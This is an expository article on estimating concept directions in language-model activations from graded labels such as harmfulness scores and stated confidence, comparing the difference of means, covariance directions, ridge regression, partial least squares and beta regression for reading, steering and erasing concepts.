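# Estimating concept directions in neural activations from continuous behavioral labels

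## Activations, graded behavioral labels and what a concept direction is for

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space that represents one property of the text the network is processing, such as the harmfulness of a request or the model's confidence in an answer. Researchers estimate it by running a few hundred or a few thousand texts through a model, recording the activations for each one, and finding the direction in which the activations change along with the property. They can then use the direction to detect the property, push the model toward or away from it, or remove it from the activations. Most of this work starts with two groups of examples, one with the property and one without it. But confidence and harmfulness come in degrees, so each example can be given a score instead. There are several ways to estimate a direction from these scores, and they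 generally give different vectors.

### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists one layer at a time, and a final step converts the last token's final list into a probability for every token that could come next. An activation is the list at a given layer and token position. Its length, d, depends on the model. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), a study of how models represent harmful requests in different languages, uses two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers, d = 3,584) and Aya-Expanse-8B (32 layers, d = 4,096). A 100-token prompt produces 2,800 activations in the Qwen model, so a researcher has to choose which ones to study. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because the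 model has then processed the whole request but has not yet written anything.

Each activation is a point in d-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space, and a point can lie far along many of them at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input whose activation extends far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "tallness". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the idea as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept present in the input.

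Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version has plenty of support and is hard to refute. The evidence for graded quantities is mixed, as the survey lists linear representations of latitude, longitude and book release dates, but a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition.

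Small changes in how a concept is defined can also determine how well a linear classifier recovers it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, concept definition and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

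### Reading, steering and erasing

Reading a concept means estimating how strongly it is present from the activation h, using a probe, a small model that predicts the label from h. If the probe is linear, its weights form a vector w, and the reading is the inner product w·h, up to a constant. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reads character traits this way, by averaging the layer-20 activations over a model's response and projecting the average onto a trait vector. Probes for harmful content usually just classify it as harmful or not. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which trains such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, lists this as a limitation because a deployed system may need a finer risk score.

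Steering changes the activation while the model runs. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, which replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a unit vector and α sets the size and sign of the change. A useful value of α depends on the length of activations at that layer, so *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) rescales the vector to the average activation length. Setting α = 0.5 then adds a vector half as long as a typical activation.

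Steering also applies to numerical attributes. In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues learned a sentiment vector from product reviews rated 1 to 5. By varying the vector's coefficient, they made two models write reviews ranging from hostile through lukewarm to glowing.

Erasing removes the concept, for example to test whether the model relies on it. With a single unit vector v, the simplest method replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v. If the concept occupies a subspace of several dimensions, the erased activation is (I − P)h, where P is the projection matrix onto that subspace. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares five ways to estimate the subspace, including LEACE, which was designed for erasure.

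A good reading direction is sensitive to the concept and not to anything else that changes the activation, while a good steering direction has to produce the right effect in later layers. Beaglehole and colleagues give a simple example in which a straight line separates two classes perfectly, but the direction perpendicular to that line is not the one that carries one class onto the other.

### Where graded labels come from

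A graded label is a continuous score y attached to an example. Some scores are computed from the model's output probabilities. The best known of these is next-token entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.9 with natural logarithms, or 17.2 bits.

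In practice, most token entropies are close to zero. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B as it worked on competition mathematics. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same skew in two collections of mathematical solutions, where the top 0.5% of tokens have an entropy of about 1.6 or more.

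Entropy has no sampling noise, since the same prompt gives the same value, and it requires no answer key. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) trains a probe on entropies from the solutions to 100 problems without marking any solution right or wrong. But entropy is an indirect measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found the highest values at words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", where a sentence could continue in several ways, and entropy can be high at a connecting word even when the model's confidence in its answer is high.

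The log-probability margin, which comes from the same computation, is the log-probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. It equals the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) computes it alongside entropy and the top token's probability in a study of medical questions. The margin is zero at a tie and has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish examples whose entropies are all close to zero.

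Stated confidence is the confidence level a model outputs when asked for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which requests an integer from 0 to 100, and divides the reply by 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three benchmarks and found that each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most frequent values made up 78–92% of the answers.

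The confidence ratings cluster at the top of the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. The ratings stayed near the top even when Dai and Wang changed the instructions to start the scale at 60. They ran the models without random sampling, so the clustering is a systematic distortion that averaging over repeated questions would not remove. A scale from 0 to 20 gave somewhat more informative ratings than one from 0 to 100.

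A third source of labels is repeated sampling. The researcher samples K answers to the same question from the model and records the fraction that are correct. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) calls this the expected success rate and estimates it with K = 50 for small models and K = 5 for a larger one that takes more compute. The label moves in steps of 1/K, and its binomial standard error is √(s(1−s)/K), where s is the true rate. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error is 0.22 with five samples and 0.07 with fifty. The success rate is bounded by 0 and 1, and for a capable model few questions fall strictly between them. This method also requires a known correct answer, which rules out most open-ended requests.

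For properties like harmfulness the score has to come from an outside judge. Sometimes the judges are people. In the Civil Comments dataset, which *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes, at least ten annotators rated most comments, and the toxicity label is the fraction who called the comment toxic. More often now the judge is another language model. StrongREJECT, a widely used scorer, combines three judgments, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula:

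score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 0 or 1. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the scorer rescales both to between 0 and 1. A response that complies and gets a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625. Every refusal scores exactly zero, however it is worded. A single pass of the judge can produce only nine different scores.

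Model judges make larger errors than trained people, and their errors are systematic. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that in essay scoring, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while model judges differed from one another by 15–33%. On essays with a 1,000-point scale, model judges also compressed the range, scoring the weakest fifth 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low.

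Harmfulness judges can also be unreliable. In *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rated responses that consisted of an empty promise to help. It gave them an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, even though its instructions said to treat such responses as harmless. In *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), StrongREJECT scores correlated at only 0.41 with a second model's head-to-head comparisons. Judges can agree with humans on the coarser question of whether a response is harmful. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of mental-health counseling, a model's severity ratings matched human verdicts in 78–87% of cases when severity was reduced to two classes. Judges' scores can also hit a ceiling, as *PERSONA* (2026) reports for a 0–100 scale on personality traits that the model's training had already encouraged.

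### One dataset, three procedures

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, each with a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and stores the layer-20 activation at the last token of every prompt. The activation h is a vector of d numbers with mean μ, and the label y is the score, with mean ȳ. The d × d covariance matrix Σ is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ, and its entries measure how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, whatever the cause. The vector Cov(h, y) is the average of (h − μ)(y − ȳ), and each of its d entries measures how one coordinate varies with the score.

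The simplest procedure cuts the scores into two groups and subtracts the mean activation of the low group from that of the high group. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cuts a toxicity score at 0.5 in this way, but then fits a classifier. Miao and Ungar keep only the extremes, comparing stated confidence above 0.75 with stated confidence below 0.25. If y is 1 for a fraction p of the examples and 0 for the rest, then Cov(h, y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means, so Cov(h, y) points in the same direction as the difference of means. Cov(h, y) therefore extends the difference of means to continuous scores. If a severe judge lowers every score by the same amount, Cov(h, y) does not change, but some examples move across a fixed threshold.

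Regression keeps the scores whole and looks for the weights w that best predict them. The usual form is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(h, y)

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this model to questionnaire scores for 272 subjects, rescales each weight vector to unit length, and steers with it. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) does the same with the difficulty of mathematics problems.

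The last procedure returns several directions. One version sorts the 1,000 prompts by score into ten slices of 100, averages the activations in each slice, and takes the main axes along which the ten averages differ. With two slices, this is the difference of means again. Beaglehole and colleagues instead fit a nonlinear predictor f of the score and compute its gradient at every example, which is the direction in h that raises the prediction fastest. The average of the gradients' outer products, ∇f ∇fᵀ, is a d-by-d matrix called the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its top eigenvectors span the directions on which the predictor depends most. If f is linear, every gradient equals w and the method returns the regression direction.

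All of these methods can use the same activations, so comparing them directly takes little extra work. Hsu and colleagues extract a mean difference, a logistic regression direction and an AGOP direction from the same set of labeled prompts, which contains 200 prompts for most of their tasks.

Advocates of the difference of means argue that it captures how activations move when the concept changes, and that it is therefore the vector to add. Advocates of regression argue that splitting the scores into groups discards information, and that the inverse of Σ corrects for variation unrelated to the label. Those who estimate a subspace argue that a concept can occupy several dimensions or have a curved relation to the score, so any single vector may miss part of it.

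The procedures differ in their target, their theoretical guarantees, the sample size they need and their sensitivity to confounding. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) distinguishes the filter, the direction from which a probe reads the concept, from the direction along which the classes differ. Multiplying a filter w by the covariance matrix Σ gives its pattern, the direction in which activations move on average as the reading changes. For unpenalized regression Σw is Cov(h, y), so the choice of target depends partly on which of two linked vectors the user needs. Some of the procedures provably recover the right direction even when the score depends on it through an unknown curve, but the proofs assume things about the distribution of h that activations may not satisfy. For d = 3,584, Σ has 6.4 million distinct entries, far more than 1,000 prompts can determine. If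 the harmful prompts are also longer, or concern chemistry, every procedure can pick up length or chemistry along with harm, though not necessarily to the same degree. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a skewed mix of topics reduced a mean-based steering vector's score by 46% and a subspace method's by 12%.

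## The case for the difference of means

*Selective Steering* (2026) calls the difference of means the most established way to construct a steering vector. The argument for it assumes a simple model of how activations vary with a concept, and most of the argument still applies when graded labels replace two groups of examples.

### Computing the vector

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the best-known version, contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced. It starts from N contrast pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the behavior of interest and the other with the letter for its opposite. The researcher runs both through the model, stores the activations at a chosen layer and token, subtracts within each pair and averages:

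v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the pairs would leave v unchanged. Pairing helps because it puts the same questions in both groups, so topic and wording cancel in the subtraction.

Many datasets have no natural pairs. A common workaround, given in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset, μ, from the mean of the examples that show the behavior, μ₁. If those examples make up a share p of the data and the others have mean μ₀, then μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. So μ₁ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), which is shorter than μ₁ − μ₀ but has the same direction.

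Every layer and token position yields a different candidate direction. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers either try the candidates and keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect, or rank them by a statistic such as their similarity to one another. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes typical choices. It takes activations at the point where the model starts its response, and uses layer 40 because a probe's accuracy has leveled off there and half the network remains to process the steered activations. It then scales the vector v to unit length and adds αv at every token position, using a run with α = 0 as the control.

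*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a vector works by steering with several multipliers and measuring the model's preference for the target answer as a difference in logits. The vector's steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these differences against the multipliers.

### Making two groups from a graded score

With a graded label, the researcher has to decide where the groups begin and end. A median split compares the top half of the ranking with the bottom half. It uses every example, but it works poorly when scores cluster at one value. For example, most token entropies are close to zero, so a median split would compare tokens with almost no entropy with all the rest.

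Studies of confidence more often keep only the extremes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean of the 25 lowest-ranked trials, where the model chose "No chance", from the mean of the 25 highest, where it chose "Almost certain". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses the top and bottom 100. It restricts both groups to correct answers and balances them across the four answer positions to keep the vector from encoding which option the model picked. For harmfulness, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) compares responses of severity 3 with those of severity 0 and leaves out the grades in between.

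Each of these vectors is a weighted sum of the activations, Σ aᵢhᵢ, whose weights add up to zero. A median split of n examples gives each example in the top half a weight of 2/n and each in the bottom half −2/n. Comparing the top k examples with the bottom k gives them weights of 1/k and −1/k, and gives the rest zero. Weights proportional to the centered scores, aᵢ = (yᵢ − ȳ)/n, give Cov(h, y), the covariance direction. The first two weightings discard some of the information in the scores, and how much this worsens the estimate depends on how noisy the scores are.

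### The covariance identity

The research group EleutherAI, in a post on concept erasure, gives a short proof that Cov(h, y) points along the difference of means when the label is 0 or 1. Let p again be the share of ones. The average of hy is pμ₁, because examples with y = 0 contribute nothing, and the average of y is p. Therefore

Cov(h, y) = pμ₁ − pμ = p(μ₁ − μ) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The last step uses the relation between μ₁ − μ and μ₁ − μ₀ derived above. The variance of a 0/1 label is also p(1 − p), so Cov(h, y)/Var(y) equals the difference of means in both direction and length.

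For a graded label, each entry of the same ratio is the slope from a regression of one activation coordinate on the score, so the vector is the average change in the activation for a one-point rise in the score. Suppose four prompts have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and one activation coordinate has values of 1, 1.4, 2.6 and 3. The slope is 2. A median split gives 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6, which is the slope times 0.8, the gap between the groups' average scores. If activations change linearly with the score, a median split changes the vector's length but not its direction, apart from sampling error.

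The ratio also gives the smallest edit that removes all linear information about the label. EleutherAI's formula replaces h with h − (y − ȳ)Cov(h, y)/Var(y), which subtracts from each activation the part its score predicts. For two groups of equal size, this moves each group halfway toward the other. The edit requires a label for every example and can make the concept easier for a nonlinear model to recover.

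The covariance direction is also the first component of partial least squares, a regression method that finds the projection of h with the largest covariance with the label. For a unit vector v, Cov(v·h, y) = v·Cov(h, y), which is largest when v points along Cov(h, y). *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes a version for several labels at once, which uses singular vectors of the matrix of covariances between activations and labels. With one label, the matrix has a single column, and the singular vector is that column scaled to unit length.

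*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steers with a partial least squares direction for answer correctness, fitted to 200 questions. On 617 other questions, moving from the most negative to the most positive steering strength had an effect of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction had a statistically nonsignificant effect of −0.8 points.

### Why averaging should recover the concept

Suppose an activation has the form h = cv + r, where c is the level of the concept in that example, v is the concept vector and r is the rest of the activation. If r is independent of c, then Cov(h, c) = Var(c)v, which points along v. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with a second concept included in r. The argument places no restriction on the covariance of r, so the coordinates of r may be correlated, and some may vary a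 thousand times more than others, without changing Cov(h, c).

The label does not have to equal c, either. If the score y is a distorted, noisy version of c, and r is independent of both, then Cov(h, y) = Cov(c, y)v. A judge that compresses the top of the scale, as model judges did on the earlier essays, changes the length of the vector but not its direction. This is a big advantage for graded behavioral labels, few of which have a trustworthy scale.

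The difference of means also doesn't require estimating or inverting the covariance matrix Σ, and it has no penalty λ to tune. For two groups of n₁ and n₀ independent examples, the expected squared error of the vector is T(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where T is the total variance of the activations within a group, so doubling the size of both groups halves this error.

The argument requires r to be independent of the score y. If the two are correlated, for example because harmful prompts are longer, the estimate contains an extra term, Cov(r, y), that more data will not remove. The method's supporters address this by building pairs that differ only in the concept.

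Fel and colleagues also compare the difference of means with other methods in a family called continuum regression. Each method finds the unit direction that maximizes R² × V^γ, where R² is the squared correlation between the projected activations and the label, and V is the variance of the projection. At γ = 0, only prediction matters, and this is the least-squares regression direction. As γ grows, the direction approaches the first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance, whatever its cause. The difference of means is the solution at γ = 1.

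They tested the family on two image classifiers whose training photographs showed every water bird on water and every land bird on land. During training, they penalized the classifiers for relying on the background, which they represented by a single direction. With the least-squares direction, accuracy on the worst-affected combination of bird and background was only 61–63%. Accuracy rose steeply with γ and levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2. With the difference of means, it exceeded 94% for the penalties they tried. One classifier gained a further 1.5 points near γ = 1.5, so the difference of means was close to the best choice but not always the best. The experiment tested how well the directions work for changing what a model relies on, and did not test how well they work for reading the concept.

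For steering, Im and Li prove that adding the mean difference to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This follows because a mean minimizes squared error. It does not follow that this shift has the best effect on the model's output, so their experiments are stronger evidence. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model toward seven behaviors, including refusal and corrigibility. Averaged over the seven, the model chose the target answer 75% of the time with the mean difference, 57% with a classifier's weight vector, and 53% with the first principal component of the paired differences.

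Im and Li may have put the classifier at a disadvantage by limiting multipliers to 3, since in their own illustration its vector pointed roughly the right way but was far too short. Principal components scored low, but when *SwordBench* (2026) steered image representations to counteract watermarks and image corruptions, methods based on them outperformed the difference of means.

### A worst-case guarantee

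Labels rarely match the concept a model uses internally. A researcher may label prompts as harmful or harmless while the model represents something closer to illegality. EleutherAI published a proof, which later papers credit to Belrose, that the difference of means is the safest direction to add in this situation.

Suppose the label is 0 or 1 and the model's own concept has a linear predictor η(h) = β·h + b, where h is the activation and the researcher does not know the weights β. Adding a unit vector u to h changes the predictor's output by u·β, so if β were known, the best choice of u would be β scaled to unit length. The proof assumes only that η predicts the researcher's labels with a lower average loss than any constant guess, and that the loss is convex and never rises as the output moves toward the correct label. The usual classification losses meet both conditions on the loss.

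If β·δ were zero or negative, where δ is the difference of means, the predictor's average output would be no higher on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each output with its group's average cannot increase the expected loss. Replacing both averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, since the two are equal or in the wrong order. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the predictor, which contradicts the assumption. So β·δ must be positive, and adding δ raises the output of every predictor that meets the assumption.

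Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 meets the assumption after suitable rescaling and a change of constant. If u points in any direction other than δ, some of these β have a negative dot product with u, and steering along u would push the model's concept the wrong way. The difference of means is therefore the only direction guaranteed to have the right sign.

The guarantee does not cover the size of the effect, which can be arbitrarily close to zero in the worst case. It also applies only to a linear predictor of the model's concept, but the later layers that respond to steering are nonlinear.

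EleutherAI's theorem covers binary concepts, but the argument extends to graded labels if the loss is squared error. The best constant guess has a loss of Var(y). The loss of η is at least Var(η) + Var(y) − 2Cov(η, y), so it can be lower than Var(y) only if Cov(η, y) is positive. Because Cov(η, y) = β·Cov(h, y), β must then have a positive inner product with Cov(h, y). Conversely, if β has a positive inner product with Cov(h, y), a small enough multiple of β gives a lower loss than the best constant guess. Cov(h, y) therefore replaces δ in the argument.

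### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of methods in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 concepts. For each concept, they used 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contain the concept, and the model under study wrote the others. They tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The detection test measures whether a method gives higher scores to texts that contain the concept than to texts that don't, including hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it toward the concept. A model judge rates the presence of the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency,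 each from 0 to 2. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. Wu and colleagues scaled the vectors in the table below to unit length and chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, so no vector scored lower because it was too short. They computed the scores on instructions they had not used to choose the strength.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
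|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many features. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to make the model produce text that contains it.

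In detection, the first three methods were statistically tied. The task was also fairly easy, as a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Steering separated the methods more clearly. The difference of means scored 0.239, more than twice as high as the linear probe, although both used the same labels and had nearly the same accuracy as detectors. That is still a poor score, well below ReFT-r1 and about a quarter of what a written prompt achieved. AxBench therefore supports choosing the difference of means over a classifier's weights, but not over ReFT-r1. Training a vector on the model's output did not always help, since one trained only to make the positive example responses more likely scored 0.026. All of AxBench's labels are binary, so it does not directly test regression on a graded score.

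### Scaling to 1,036 concepts

The main expense of the method is finding good contrast pairs. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write them for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. Each concept has an opposite, such as deception for honesty, and a one-sentence description of the contrast. A model invents a setup, then writes two stories from it, one for each side. This produced 1,000 stories for each side of each concept, or 2,072,000 in total, across five languages, ten genres and two generating models, for about $500. Each concept's vector is the difference between the average activations of its two sides, leaving out the first 50 tokens of every story.

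With 8 stories per side, the vectors already classified new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But their directions were still unstable, since two vectors for the same concept computed from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity reached 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories per side and was above 0.99 with 500.

Simple averaging predicts much of this improvement. If independent noise is the only source of disagreement, two estimates from n examples per side should have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + k/n), for some constant k. Fitting k to the results for 8 stories predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches the data. For 500, the formula gives about 0.98, slightly less than Scherbakov and colleagues found. But two estimates can agree closely and still share an error, for example if the generating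 models tend to use a particular style for one side of a contrast.

The vectors generalized beyond the data used to build them. When Scherbakov and colleagues built them without the stories in one language or from one of the two generating models, the vectors still classified the omitted stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.99. In samples of real chats and web pages, a model judge confirmed at least one clear example of every concept among the texts its vector ranked highest. This shows that each vector can find examples of its concept, but it doesn't measure how often the vector gives false positives.

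Steering scores averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2 at the best layer and strength for each of three models. The scoring rules come from AxBench, where the difference of means scored 0.239, but the results are not comparable. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote prompts about each concept's theme, which gave the model an opportunity to express the concept, whereas AxBench used unrelated instructions. They also did not test other estimation methods on the same stories, so the study shows that the difference of means works at scale but not that it is the best use of the data.

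### When one vector mixes several concepts

The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the unsafe responses in a dataset cover hacking, explosives and disinformation, their mean difference mixes all three, and steering with it may bring out any one of them. Hiramatsu and colleagues aimed to separate these components.

They matched each token's activation in the positive group with its nearest neighbor in the negative group and subtracted, which gave many difference vectors. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from about 4 of 16 learned vectors, using only positive multiples. To find out what each learned vector represented, they steered with it and had a model judge describe the change. For the contrast between severity 3 and severity 0, some learned vectors represented cyberattacks, explosives, human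 trafficking and disinformation. Others made the model describe the request as illegal, which is closer to a refusal than to unsafe behavior.

To measure how mixed a vector was, Hiramatsu and colleagues used it to steer responses to 128 instructions, had a judge name the main concept in each response, and computed the average similarity of these descriptions. In seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, the difference of means scored between 0.14 and 0.24, while the separated vectors averaged between 0.29 and 0.55. In the eighth, the difference of means scored 0.50 and the separated vectors 0.44, because the difference of means had come to represent cyberattacks almost exclusively. Part of the separated vectors' advantage comes from keeping only 2 to 7 of the 16 in each case. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen individual differences produced some of the improvement,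 but in most settings not all of it.

A supporter of the difference of means can reply that the method correctly returned broad vectors because the contrasts were broad. One dataset compared biomedical answers with general instructions, and the other compared every kind of severe harm with safe responses. Scherbakov and colleagues avoid much of this problem by specifying the opposite of each concept and holding the setup fixed. The reply is weaker for graded harmfulness, because a single score combines many kinds of harm and choosing different pairs doesn't reduce them to one kind. Regressing on the same score also returns one vector, so the problem is not specific to averaging.

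Projecting the activations of both groups onto the line through their means can show when the difference of means is a poor summary of the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses this check and finds that steering tends to be reliable when the groups separate along that line. In some datasets the groups overlap heavily along that line, even though a linear classifier can separate them fairly well in another direction.

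## The case for regression on graded labels

Regression can find a direction that separates two groups even when they overlap along the line through their means, because it corrects for variation in the activations that is unrelated to the label. It also predicts a score for any new activation, so a researcher can edit an activation until its predicted score reaches a chosen value.

### Least squares

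Least squares picks the weights w and the constant b that minimize the average of (y − b − w·h)². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = Cov(h, y), so w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y) when Σ has an inverse.

A two-dimensional example shows what the inverse does. Let c be a prompt's harmfulness and r its length, independent of each other, with variances of 1 and 4. Suppose the first activation coordinate is c + r, the second is r, and the label is c. Only the first coordinate is correlated with harmfulness, so the covariance direction is (1, 0). Projecting onto it gives c + r, which has a correlation of 0.45 with harmfulness. Least squares gives (1, −1), which recovers c exactly. The second coordinate carries no information about harmfulness, but subtracting it from the first cancels the length. A difference of means gives the second coordinate zero weight because both groups have the same average length.

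When the label is 0 or 1, the least-squares weights are proportional to the linear discriminant analysis direction (*Surrogate Aided Unsupervised Recovery of Sparse Signals in Single Index Models*, 2017). That direction is the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix times the difference of means. Least squares therefore extends the discriminant direction to graded labels, just as Cov(h, y) extends the difference of means.

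The formula fails when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because the Σ estimated from n examples has rank at most n − 1 and so has no inverse, as *Penalized Partial Least Squares Based on B-Splines Transformations* explains. With 1,000 prompts and 3,584 dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors will usually fit the training scores perfectly, and others would fit shuffled scores just as well. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (Jung, 2016) gives an example with 2,530 gene measurements from 56 lung cancer patients. When the data are projected onto the unpenalized directions, all patients with the same cancer subtype land on a single point. New patients would be more spread out, because the exact overlap is an effect of the high dimension.

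### From least squares to the covariance direction

Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖² to the squared error, which gives w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Cov(h, y). For any positive λ the inverse exists. Let uⱼ be the j-th principal component of the activations and sⱼ the variance along it. The component of w along uⱼ is then

uⱼ·Cov(h, y) / (sⱼ + λ)

At λ = 0, the divisor is the variance itself. When λ is much larger than every variance, all the divisors are nearly equal, so w points along Cov(h, y). It also becomes very short, but rescaling it to unit length fixes that. The covariance direction is therefore ridge regression with an infinite penalty. In the example with harmfulness c and length r, the penalty has the following effect:

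| Penalty λ | Direction, up to length | Reading | Correlation with harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | c | 1.00 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | c + 0.5r | 0.71 |
| 36 | (1, −0.1) | c + 0.9r | 0.49 |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | c + r | 0.45 |

Regression gives the best reading without a penalty if data is unlimited. With limited data, dividing by a very small variance magnifies sampling noise. A moderate penalty λ corrects for the few directions with variances well above λ and treats the many low-variance directions almost as averaging would.

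Jung proves that this path coincides with part of continuum regression, the family that Fel and colleagues tested on water birds and land birds. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the matching ridge penalty rises from zero to infinity. The rise in accuracy that Fel and colleagues found therefore also shows the effect of raising the ridge penalty, though only for changing what a classifier relies on. For classifying new examples in Jung's real datasets, cross-validation chose values of γ between 0.2 and 2.19, so neither extreme was best.

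The choice between regression and averaging is partly a choice of penalty, and a researcher can try several penalties on held-out examples. But the penalty that gives the best score predictions may not give the best steering.

Partial least squares moves between the same two endpoints in whole steps. It starts with the covariance direction, removes from the activations everything that the reading along this direction explains, and finds the covariance direction of what remains. After L rounds, it predicts the score from the L readings. *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (2023) gives an equivalent description, in which the method is least squares with w limited to combinations of

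Cov(h, y), Σ Cov(h, y), …, Σᴸ⁻¹Cov(h, y)

With one component, the only possible direction is Cov(h, y). With enough components, the result is ordinary least squares, and in the example above two are enough.

### Beta regression for scores between 0 and 1

A linear model can predict a harmfulness of 1.2 or −0.1. Beta regression avoids this by modeling the log-odds of the average score:

log(m / (1 − m)) = b + w·h

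Individual scores for activation h follow a beta distribution with mean m and variance m(1 − m)/(1 + φ). The variance shrinks toward both ends of the scale, where a bounded score has less room to vary. Maximum likelihood estimation gives the values of b, w and φ.

The vector w is again a direction in activation space, but equal steps along it now produce equal changes in the log-odds rather than in the score. A step that raises the predicted score from 0.50 to 0.73 raises a score of 0.95 only to 0.98.

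The likelihood contains the logarithms of y and 1 − y, so it can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 1. This matters for StrongREJECT, which gives every refusal a zero. Researchers can move these scores slightly away from 0 and 1, or use logistic regression with fractional labels, which accepts both values.

### Recovering the direction when the link is unknown

Model judges compress their scales and stated confidence bunches near 100, so scores are rarely linear in anything in the activations. A theorem from the 1980s shows that a linear fit can still find the right direction.

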